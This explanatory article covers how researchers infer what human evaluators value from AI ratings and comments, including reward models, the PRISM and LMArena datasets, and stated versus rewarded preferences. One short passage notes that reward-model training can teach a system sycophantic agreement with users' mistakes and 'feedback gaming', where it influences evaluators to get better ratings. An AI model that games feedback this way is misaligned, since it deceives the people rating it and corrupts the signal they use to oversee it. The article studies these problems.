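# Inferring what human evaluators value in AI responses from their ratings and comments

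## Ratings, comments and the preferences behind them

An evaluator is anyone who judges AI responses, whether a paid annotator, an ordinary user or an expert overseer. Evaluators leave a record of their verdicts and, much less often, their reasons. Researchers use this record to infer which qualities matter to which evaluators, and how much.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt and gets two answers. One says in 50 words to blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water, and wash it. The other, at 150 words, puts the same steps in a numbered list, warns that hot water can set the stain, and ends with a friendly line. She picks the longer answer. She may have wanted the warning, found the list easier to follow, or liked the tone. She may have taken the length as a sign of care without reading to the end, or she may have already heard about hot water and trusted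 the answer that agreed with her. Her choice fits all of these explanations equally well, but a developer would build a different chatbot depending on which one they acted on.

### What each kind of feedback records

A pairwise choice records which of two responses to the same prompt an evaluator preferred, but not by how much, why, or whether either response was any good. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous AI models, visitors can also vote for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a voter who rejects both answers when neither meets her threshold of acceptability and otherwise prefers the better one, so her threshold can change without changing how she ranks the two answers. Across fourteen pairs of unchanged models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both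 are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

People who give a thumbs up or thumbs down are also judging the response against their own standard, so these ratings probably drift in the same way. Each rating records one bit about one response, without comparing it to an alternative. A thumbs down on a medical answer could mean that the answer was wrong, too long or unwelcome news. If users press neither button, there is no record of what they thought.

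Numerical scores also record how much better a person rated one response than another. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants never saw. They chose scores partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings but can't turn rankings back into scores. For example, scores of 90 and 40 produce the same ranking as scores of 62 and 60. They acknowledge that scoring takes more thought than choosing, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that one person's 70 may not match another's.

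Comments come closest to giving a reason. PRISM's participants wrote an average of 29 words about each conversation as a whole. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, instead collected explanations of individual choices, such as one annotator's praise for a response's "measured advice". Commenters write only what they noticed and thought worth typing, so they leave out any quality that swayed them without their noticing. They also seldom say how much one quality mattered relative to another.

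Edits locate a fault more precisely than comments do, because the evaluator changes specific words. Her reasons are still a guess, since a deleted sentence may have been false, rude or just unnecessary. She may have approved of the text she left alone, or she may not have paid attention to it.

### From choices to a reward model

Developers use these judgments to train AI systems, usually through a reward model, which learns to predict human judgments and produces a score that serves as the training signal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked one of two responses at each turn. The researchers trained a second model, which they call a preference model, to give a candidate response a single score based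 on the conversation, so that the picked responses tended to score higher than the others. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that scored higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then

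P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the model's reward for A is 1 higher than for B, the penalty is 0.31 when the evaluator picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. The formula uses only reward differences, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. A high reward therefore does not by itself mean that anyone found the response good.

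According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMArena ranks AI models with a rescaled version of the same formula, giving each model one score. This is close to the formula's original use, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) identifies as ranking sports teams. Sports teams play each other repeatedly, but in a reward model each "player" is a single response to a single prompt, and in both PRISM and the Anthropic data only one annotator judged each prompt. So nobody observes the 73% for a given pair, and the model has to estimate it from similar pairs. This seems to work when the new pairs resemble the training data. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on their helpfulness data predicted the rates of human choice very well.

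A reward model can predict people's choices well without identifying the reasons for them. For example, two deliberately crude models could score the answers about the wine stain. A length model gives 1 point per 100 words and ignores everything else, while a warning model gives 1 point for mentioning hot water. Both score the longer answer 1 point higher and predict that 73% of people would choose it. As long as the longer answers in the data also contain the useful warnings, more of the same data can't distinguish the models. Their predictions differ on a new pair in which a 50-word answer has the warning and a 150-word answer doesn't. The length model predicts that 27% of people would choose the short answer, and the warning model predicts 73%.

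Real reward models are far harder to interpret than these two. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that such models can accurately predict which response a judge will prefer without giving any insight into why. Bai and colleagues give an example in which two responses answer a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing, and the other explains the Electoral College fluently but gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). Their preference model strongly favoured the fluent one, and its score is compatible with two explanations. The model may have learned from the crowdworkers to favour thorough-sounding prose, or it may have erred because a person wrote both responses and it had trained only on text from language models. Bai and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

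### Implicit, stated and endorsed preferences

An aspect is a quality that varies between responses and may affect a judgment, such as length, accuracy or tone. Its aspect weight is how much a judgment changes when a response has more of that aspect and the other aspects stay fixed. In the length model above, length has a weight of 1 point per 100 words and the warning has a weight of 0. The main difficulty is keeping the other aspects fixed, since longer responses usually also contain more facts, caveats and formatting.

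An evaluator's implicit preference is what she favors in her judgments, whether or not she has said so or knows it. Many researchers call this a revealed preference, but Kirk and colleagues use "contextual preference" because economists attach particular assumptions to the older term. Her stated preference is what she says matters, in a survey, a setting or a comment. Her endorsed preference is what she would stand by after learning the relevant facts and reflecting. For example, the owner of the stained shirt might pick long answers nearly every time but tell a survey that she likes short ones. If she learned that the extra 100 words mostly repeated the steps but included a warning that saved the shirt, she might settle on short answers that keep the warnings, a preference she had expressed in neither her choices nor her survey answer.

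Predicting a choice, describing what drives it and deciding whether to act on it are separate tasks. For example, Bai and colleagues told Anthropic's crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest responses, yet the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A model that scored links highly could predict many of those choices. Prediction is usually measured by reconstruction accuracy, which *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of held-out human choices that a system reproduces. Guessing between two responses gets 50%. To describe what drove the choices, a researcher would have to show that the links themselves mattered, and not the length or apparent thoroughness that came with them. Even perfect accuracy would not show that an assistant should produce more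 dead links, which the workers would presumably not want after clicking on one.

LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to compare or score responses, now do some of the judging in place of people. A reward model takes its standard from a set of human choices, whereas a judge takes its standard from the prompt and its own training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o decide which of two responses better fitted a given value. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was right 85.8% of the time for secular against traditional values and 78.3% for self-expression against survival. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls such judges a scalable and explainable way to approximate human preferences. They are scalable, but their explainability is doubtful because, as Clifford and colleagues stress, verdicts can vary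 substantially with the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt even when the written criteria stay the same.

### Four public datasets

Much of the research draws on the same four collections of human judgments.

| Dataset | Evaluators | What they recorded | Written reasons | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers | The more helpful, or the more harmful, of two responses | None | 169,352 comparisons |
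| PRISM | 1,500 participants born in 75 countries | A score from 1 to 100 for each response, plus a survey of priorities | One comment per conversation | 68,371 scored responses |
| LMArena | Visitors to a website | A better, B better, tie, or both bad | None | 1,799,991 votes in the log of August 2024 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | The best of four responses | For 44% of comparisons | 233,319 comparisons |

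For Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset, Bai and colleagues largely let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful. For the harmlessness half, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the worse response. Workers could mark how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest comparisons and counted the rest equally. The researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time. Any single account of what "the evaluators" valued therefore averages over people with different standards, and readers cannot separate those standards afterwards because the release does not distinguish between annotators.

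PRISM links every score to a person. Participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them, then held conversations in which up to four of 21 models answered their opening message. Afterwards they rated the winning response on the same qualities and explained why they chose it. Researchers can therefore compare a person's stated priorities with their scores. But the conversations are unusual, because Kirk and colleagues steered many of them towards values and controversial subjects and told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the scores. This limit makes PRISM poorly suited to studying how people react to very long answers.

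LMArena began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. It reports more than 82 million votes on its website. Visitors write their own prompts and learn the names of the two models only after voting, so a model's reputation doesn't influence the vote. The log that Chen and colleagues studied contains the vote, the time, the language and the length of each answer, but no text. Its voter identifier is based on a network address, so one identifier may cover a household, and one person may have several. Another release of the data, used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), has no voter identifiers.

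Researchers at Meta built the Community Alignment dataset because evaluators can't show a preference for a kind of response they are never offered. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a language model in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included a response that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, and they used this method to generate candidates for the dataset. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can measure how much evaluators disagree.

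### What the inferences are for

Developers want to check what their training data will teach a model. LMArena tells visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained", and a vote can affect training whatever the voter's reason for it. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in HH-RLHF preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while LMArena voters tended to vote against refusals. Developers commonly mix preference datasets, and one who mixed these two would train a model on conflicting preferences about refusals. A developer who finds the conflict can relabel or remove the examples that cause it.

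An audit can also expose unwanted incentives. Training against a reward model produces more of whatever raises the score, including dead links and agreement with the user's mistakes. A system may even learn feedback gaming, getting better ratings by influencing the evaluator rather than improving the response.

Personalization needs weights for each individual. Movva and colleagues point out that a developer who knows these weights can change some aspects of the responses and leave others alone, so a user can get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting answers that echo her politics. Asking users what they want, as settings pages do, is simpler, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found in the PRISM data that people's stated priorities do little to predict which concrete features they rate highly.

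## What people say they want and what they reward

Developers could ask evaluators what they value instead of inferring it from votes and scores. Asking is easy and produces answers in plain words, but it works only if people know what drives their judgments and describe it in terms that developers can match to features of a response. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people know their own reasons. A recent analysis of the PRISM data suggests that matching people's words to features of responses is at least as big a problem.

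### Explaining one's own judgments

The classic case for doubting the reasons people give for their choices is Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their own studies, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the 52 shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly, virtually all denied that it had affected their choice.

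Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, people might say they liked a pair of stockings for its weave or sheerness, but not for its place on a table, because that doesn't seem a plausible reason.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers then judged the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. For judgments of intelligence, their reports closely matched the true effects, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For how much readers liked her, the correlation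 was −0.31, and for her sympathy and flexibility it was close to zero.

Other people who had never seen the file guessed how such details would affect them. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports on all four judgments and were just as accurate about intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report doesn't show self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

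Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the real cause of a judgment accurately when that cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. Training also helps. In studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, the importance they said they gave each piece of information corresponded at least partly to its influence on their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these professionals were reciting rules they had learned. Annotators who work from written guidelines might do the same.

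The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics later questioned the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant study found evidence that readers had some access to their reasons. So the studies justify checking people's stated reasons but not ignoring them. A chatbot user who says she picked an answer because it was informative may be right, but anyone could have guessed that reason without seeing her choice.

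### Cues and qualities

Evaluators also can't directly see many of the qualities they care about. The owner of the wine-stained shirt can't tell by reading the advice whether it is accurate, so she judges it by its length, tidy steps and confident tone. Psychologists describe this kind of judgment with the lens model, following work by Kenneth Hammond in 1955. In the model, a judge infers hidden qualities from visible cues, and one cue can suggest several qualities.

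An overall impression can also affect how people judge particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the cold version mostly found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The first group insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, but the experiment showed that the dislike came first. An evaluator who enjoys a friendly answer might likewise rate it as more accurate.

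Researchers who work with the lens model use policy capturing to estimate how much each cue matters to a person. They collect many of her judgments, calculate how these change with each cue, and compare the resulting weights with the ones she reports. The weights can differ because she lacks insight, because she judges inconsistently, or because the researcher measured something other than what she meant. If she says she values "informative" answers and the researcher counts numerals, the researcher can infer little about her self-knowledge from a poor match.

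### What PRISM participants rewarded

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues compared what PRISM participants said they valued with what they rewarded. The working paper covers 29,347 responses that 1,396 participants scored at the start of 7,978 conversations. The median gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same prompt was 52 points out of 100. Comparing responses within a conversation removes differences between generous and harsh scorers and between easy and hard prompts.

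The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each response. They designed seven of them to match attributes in the survey. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words, and for safety they counted cautionary phrases such as "be careful". The survey had not asked about the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and language that refuses or disclaims, such as "as an AI". They then fitted this equation to the scores:

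score = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error.

The constants c, m and p stand for the conversation, the AI model that wrote the response, and the response's position. Each x is how far the response is from its conversation's average on one feature, in standard deviations (typical distances from the average). Each w is an aspect weight in rating points.

Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, with the other measured features held fixed. The same increase in relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, and in lists and headings 1.93. Refusal or disclaimer language lowered the score by 2.14 points, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference. By these figures, a response that was one standard deviation longer and had one standard deviation more refusal language would score 3.42 points higher than an otherwise similar response.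 If it were also one standard deviation less relevant, the two would score about the same.

Length mattered this much despite PRISM's 50-word limit. In later turns, where participants compared two responses from the same model, the weight on length fell to 1.84 but stayed positive. These weights are associations, because no one varied length while holding content fixed. Longer responses may score higher partly because they contain useful detail that the other features don't measure. Model and position alone explain 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations, and adding all twelve features raises this to only 25.6%.

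Participants' ratings of their favourite responses on the surveyed attributes fit the lens model. They tended to see longer responses as more factual and responses with lists as more helpful, but these links were weak. The count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to perceived factuality, and the count of cautionary phrases was almost unrelated to perceived safety. The researchers' counts were therefore poor measures of what participants perceived.

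### Three ways to measure an attribute

To find out whether people reward what they say they value, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary with a person's stated priority:

weight for a person = w + g × (her stated priority).

Most participants rated nearly every attribute as important, with averages of 90 out of 100 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality. The researchers therefore measured each priority relative to the person's other answers, in standard deviations of those answers. A positive g means that people who prioritize an attribute reward it more than others do, and a g of zero means that they reward it no more than others do.

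The answer depended on how the researchers measured the attribute. The table gives the average g across the seven attributes with all three measures in the same model. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Measure | How the researchers built it | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One feature that they designed to match the attribute, such as cautionary phrases for safety | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Lens composite | A weighted sum of all twelve features, with weights based on how well each predicts perceptions of the attribute | 0.33 (0.14) |
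| Other people's perceptions | The average rating that other participants gave the AI model on the attribute | 0.85 (0.23) |

People's stated priorities were clearly related to what they rewarded when attributes were measured by other people's perceptions, but showed no relation on average when attributes were measured by text proxies. Participants who gave high priority to an attribute gave relatively higher scores to models that others found strong on it. This link was strongest for helpfulness and fluency and weak for creativity and for reflecting the user's values. Results for lens composites fell in between, and the data couldn't reliably separate them from those for either of the other measures.

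The link between what people prioritize and what they reward seems to involve particular attributes as well as general quality. Perceived attributes rise and fall together across the 21 models, with an average correlation of 0.92, so general quality alone could have produced the link. To check this, the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute, for example by testing whether people who prioritize safety reward perceived creativity. The average g fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct matches in the same kind of statistical model.

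This result does not show that people reward individual responses for the qualities they name. The perception measure describes a whole model, so it gives the same value to a model's best and worst answers. It also averages over many people, so it has less noise than a measure of a single text. The lens composites do differ between responses, but they poorly predicted what new participants perceived. Some of the gap between 0.33 and 0.85 may therefore reflect better averaging rather than a closer match to how people think. Chen and colleagues added the comparison of all three measures after writing their analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

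### What comments revealed about length

The PRISM survey never asked about length, but participants brought it up in their comments. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find phrases such as "too long" or requests for more detail. Using these rules, they found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

People who asked for shorter answers more often also tended to reward length less. For each participant, the researchers took the share of her other conversations in which she asked for shorter answers and subtracted the share in which she asked for longer ones. For each standard deviation increase in this net share, the weight on length was 0.78 points lower. Someone who asked for shorter answers in all her other conversations would have a weight 6.16 points lower than someone who never mentioned length, enough to cancel the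 average weight of 5.56. This is an extrapolation, since hardly anyone is likely to be that consistent.

The relation held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so a participant's past requests helped predict her later scores. Comments from the same conversation, however, had no detectable relation to its scores. This is puzzling, because a complaint about length should show most clearly in the scores given with it.

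The rules missed most requests, catching only an estimated 22% of those for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones. They often missed indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. Methods designed to extract preferences from comments may catch more. An independent coder checked a sample of the requests that the rules had flagged and confirmed about three-quarters of them. Chen and colleagues caution that the errors could have biased the estimate in either direction, not just hidden a real relation.

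The priorities people stated in the survey were much worse than their comments at predicting how much they rewarded length. Once the model included the comments, people's relative priorities added no detectable information. Their raw importance ratings did add some, mainly because people who wanted an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less, which nobody had predicted. The comparison also favored the comments, because they mentioned length and the survey didn't. A survey that asked directly how long answers should be might do as well as the comments, but the PRISM data can't show whether it would.

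After each conversation, participants rated how important each attribute had been in choosing their favourite response. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the response had performed on the attribute, and had almost no relation to how much longer the response was than its rivals. Participants rated importance and performance at the same time, so they may have adjusted one rating to fit the other. Someone who says she chose an answer for its helpfulness may also be describing her impression accurately without knowing that the answer's length helped to create it. A developer who relied on these stated reasons to audit the data would probably miss the influence of length.

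### Stable tastes and weak predictions

People seem to differ in lasting ways. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each weight varied between participants and how much between one participant's conversations. They found stable differences between people for five of the twelve features: length, refusal language, coherence, density of information, and lists and headings. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's scores are spread, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would give higher scores to shorter answers.

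It is much easier to tell that people differ than to tell what a particular person wants. When the researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated her weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Participants may still have stable tastes, because simulated participants with stable tastes of the estimated size produced correlations almost as low. The researchers had too little data from each person, with an average of about 21 scores from which to estimate twelve weights. A person's weight on length also varied as much between her own conversations as between people.

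The final test was whether personal information helps predict people's choices. A model that ignored individual differences correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of responses in conversations it had not seen. Adding people's stated priorities gave no detectable improvement in any of the four ways the researchers tried. Adding demographics and experience with AI made the predictions worse by 0.55 percentage points. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points, or about one extra correct pair in 770. Adding a person's comments from other conversations produced this gain, as did adding their past liking for particular AI models, although the second gain could easily have been chance. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one that used no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

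The small gain probably has several causes. Few people made requests that the rules could detect, and weights estimated from 21 scores are mostly noise. Even a perfectly measured difference often wouldn't change a prediction, because someone who cares half as much about length as the average person still tends to prefer the longer answer. Consistent with this, individual weights slightly improved predictions of the scores but not of their order. PRISM-X, a follow-up study with 530 of the same participants, also found only marginal gains from training on a person's own preferences.

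### Insight, measurement or context

The weak link between what people say they want and what they reward has three main explanations. People may not know their own preferences, researchers may have measured the wrong things, or preferences may change with the situation.

Bad measurement is the best-supported explanation for the gap between what people say they want and how they rate responses. Survey answers showed no relation to ratings when the researchers used text proxies, but the same answers showed a clear relation when they used other people's perceptions instead. Most of the proxies had little to do with what participants perceived. A developer who finds no link between a user's settings and ratings should therefore check the measurements before concluding that the user doesn't know what she wants.

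Poor self-knowledge can't explain everything, because participants seem to know something about themselves in particular. People who give fluency a higher priority than others also favour fluent models more, and people who ask for shorter answers put less weight on length. Nisbett and Wilson could attribute accurate reports to theories that everyone shares, but a shared theory can't explain these differences between people. Participants may still know little about how a list or an extra sentence affects them. Testing that would require far more judgments from each person, and survey questions about the same features the researchers measure.

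How much people reward length also depends on context. Each standard deviation of extra length added 1.68 more points to ratings in conversations about controversial topics than in those on topics participants chose themselves, and length also added more after long prompts. A single setting for "concise" or "detailed" would therefore sometimes be wrong, even for a user who understood her tastes perfectly. Some of the variation between conversations may be noise, since people can judge the same thing differently on different occasions.

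### When scores and rankings disagree

The way a question is asked affects evaluators' answers even when they only have to judge the responses in front of them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had two groups of crowdworkers judge the same 500 pairs of AI responses. One group scored each response separately from 1 to 7, and the other saw both responses together and either picked the better one or called them equal. When the researchers turned the scores into rankings, these differed from the direct comparisons on 59.4% of pairs.

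This figure includes ties. In about 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Many of the ties probably come from the coarse scale. About 80% of the scores were above 4, so two good responses often got the same score even if readers could tell them apart side by side.

The people who gave the scores were also not the people who gave the rankings, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half an agreement when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. The same rule gives about 63% agreement between the two formats, so changing the format produced roughly as much disagreement as changing the person. The comparison isn't exact because the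 figure for the formats combines several people's judgments on each side, which should raise agreement.

Better evidence for an effect of format comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its scores and rankings disagreed on 58% of pairs, although it picked opposite winners in only about 9%. Since the same model made both sets of judgments, differences between people can't be the cause. Some human annotators' explanations also suggest an effect of format. For one pair, the annotators who ranked the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the denser one down for being dense and straying from the instructions.

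Whether people rank or score responses can also change which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings and another on its scores, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People then compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. When people ranked the responses, the reward model trained on rankings did clearly better, raising the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the one trained on scores. When people scored the responses, the two did about equally well, with gains of 4.3 points for the reward model trained on rankings and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

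## Inferring what matters from ratings and written feedback

The PRISM analysis used twelve features that researchers had chosen in advance, and its rules for reading comments caught only about a fifth of the requests about length. Other methods identify features from the comments themselves. Many of these methods come from research on product reviews, where customers leave a star rating and a few sentences, much as chatbot users might leave a score and a comment.

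### Finding the aspects people write about

Unsupervised aspect extraction identifies the qualities people discuss without needing a list of labels in advance. The older tool is a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that often appear in the same texts. In hotel reviews, for example, it might group "staff", "friendly" and "helpful". The algorithm doesn't name its groups, so a researcher has to read the words and choose a name, such as "service".

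Some groups don't correspond to anything a customer could rate. *Modeling Online Reviews with Multi-grain Topic Models* (2008) describes a topic model with separate "local" topics meant to capture aspects. On reviews of Italian restaurants, 9 of its 15 local topics matched something a diner could rate. These included service, value and waiting, but also wine, pizza and pasta, which many researchers would merge into food. The number of groups also affects the result. Researchers usually have to choose it, but the model in *Unifying Topic, Sentiment & Preference in an HDP-Based Rating Regression Model* (2018) infers it from the data.

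Neural aspect extraction uses a network that represents words as vectors rather than counts, placing words with similar uses close together. The network then learns a few aspect vectors from which it can roughly rebuild each sentence's vector. It can therefore group "courteous" with "friendly" under the same aspect even if no single reviewer used both words.

Applied to comments about chatbots, either method would probably find groups for length, accuracy and tone. These groups would show what people talk about, but not how much each aspect affects their ratings. The *Aspect-Aware Latent Factor Model* (2018) treats the amount a user writes about an aspect as a sign of its importance to her. This is closer to a stated preference than an implicit one, since Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have written nothing about the position of the stockings. Comments are still useful evidence, as the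 link between PRISM participants' requests and their weight on length suggests, and researchers can also use them to check aspects inferred from choices alone. But to estimate an aspect's weight, researchers have to connect the text to the rating.

### Splitting one rating into several

Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010), in *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, made this connection by treating an overall rating as a weighted sum of aspect ratings that the reviewer never wrote down. Suppose a reader would rate a chatbot's answer 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 for brevity. If her weights are 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, her overall rating is

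0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

A reader with the weights reversed would rate the same answer 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6, even though the two readers agree on how accurate and how brief it is.

The method has to recover the aspect ratings and the weights from the overall rating and the text. It first works out which sentences discuss which aspect, using a few seed words that the researcher supplies for each aspect, such as "price", "value" and "worth" for the price of a hotel. The algorithm assigns each sentence to the aspect whose words appear in it most often. It then adds other words that are strongly associated with each aspect's sentences to that aspect's list, and repeats the process until the lists stop changing or it reaches a limit. If the aspect were the brevity of an AI response, a researcher might supply "long" and "short", and the algorithm might add "rambling".

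Two equations then link the words to the rating:

sᵢ = βᵢ₁W₁ᵢ + βᵢ₂W₂ᵢ + … (one term for each word in the vocabulary)

r = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ + error.

Here Wⱼᵢ is word j's share of the text about aspect i, and βᵢⱼ is how positive the word is when it describes that aspect. "Detailed", for instance, could be praise for an answer's accuracy and a complaint about its length. The sum sᵢ is the hidden rating of the aspect, αᵢ is its weight, and r is the overall rating. Each review has its own weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but the β values are the same for every review.

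One overall rating can't determine the weights by itself. If a reader gives both aspects a 4, any weights produce an overall 4. And while ratings of 4 and 2 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 3.4, so do ratings of 3.8 and 3.0 with equal weights. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that weights follow a bell curve across the whole collection of reviews. The estimate for one review is a compromise between fitting its rating and staying near the average weights. With two aspects, if w is the weight on accuracy, the algorithm in effect minimizes

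(r − ws₁ − (1 − w)s₂)² / δ² + (w − μ)² / σ²,

where δ is the typical error in a rating, μ is the average weight on accuracy and σ is how much that weight varies between reviews. Suppose that δ is 0.5, μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. For the reader who gave 3.4, the estimated weight on accuracy is then 0.58, not her true 0.7. The method would understate how unusual she is, which is a sensible precaution with so little data but a drawback for anyone trying to personalize a chatbot.

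A follow-up paper, *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis without Aspect Keyword Supervision* (Wang, Lu and Zhai, 2011), removed the need for seed words by building a topic model into the method. Each word belongs to each aspect with some probability, which the ratings help determine. In one example, a hotel guest called the bathrooms small, the price reasonable and the staff friendly. The model inferred two stars for rooms and three for value, with weights of 0.41 for value, 0.32 for rooms, 0.16 for service and 0.11 for location. The guest never wrote that value mattered nearly four times as much as location, so that ratio depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Without seed words, researchers also give up control over which aspects the model finds.

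Researchers can check the inferred aspect ratings because many Tripadvisor reviewers also rate aspects such as service and rooms directly. Reviewers don't report how much weight they give each aspect, so researchers can only test the inferred weights indirectly, such as by checking whether they help predict the same person's next rating. Inference would be even harder with chatbot comments, because a user who writes only "too long" doesn't indicate whether she thought the answer was accurate.

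### When a weighted sum is the wrong formula

Even if researchers knew every aspect rating, they could still get the weights wrong by assuming that people add them up. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to answers that are both accurate and relevant, and 0 to all others. The two qualities matter equally to her. A researcher fits

score = a₁ × accurate + a₂ × relevant

to 10 answers that are both, 30 that are only accurate and 10 that are only relevant. The best-fitting weights are 0.14 for accuracy and 0.43 for relevance. Relevance looks three times as important only because the data contain three times as many answers that were accurate but irrelevant.

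Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that this can happen, and that the weights can even come out in the opposite order to the true ones. They study cases where evaluators score several known criteria as well as the whole, and they assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. This allows for thresholds and for criteria that matter more in combination. Their algorithm looks for a function f of the criteria scores x that never decreases and that minimizes

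average of (f(x) − overall score)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²,

where g is the weighted sum closest to f. When λ is zero, f can take any shape that never decreases. As λ grows, f is forced towards a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah fit the function to three-quarters of the data with 20 different values of λ, keep the value that best predicts the remaining quarter, and then refit on all the data.

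If people use a weighted sum, the algorithm is provably nearly as accurate as ordinary linear regression. If they don't, its error still shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, provided every combination of scores can occur. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of criteria grows. Ignoring slow-growing terms, halving the bound on the error takes 4 times as much data with two criteria and 64 times as much with six.

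Kitch and Shah tested the algorithm on 332,349 Tripadvisor reviews from 2019, in which guests rated six criteria and their stay overall. The average squared error in predicting the overall rating was 0.217, compared with 0.245 for linear regression. Most of the error in both cases was noise that no function of this kind could remove. The remaining error was 0.013, compared with 0.041 for linear regression. The method would therefore add little for a developer who only wants to predict ratings, but it would be more useful for learning what guests value. For example, with the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two had a large effect on the overall rating, while raising it from four to five had almost none.

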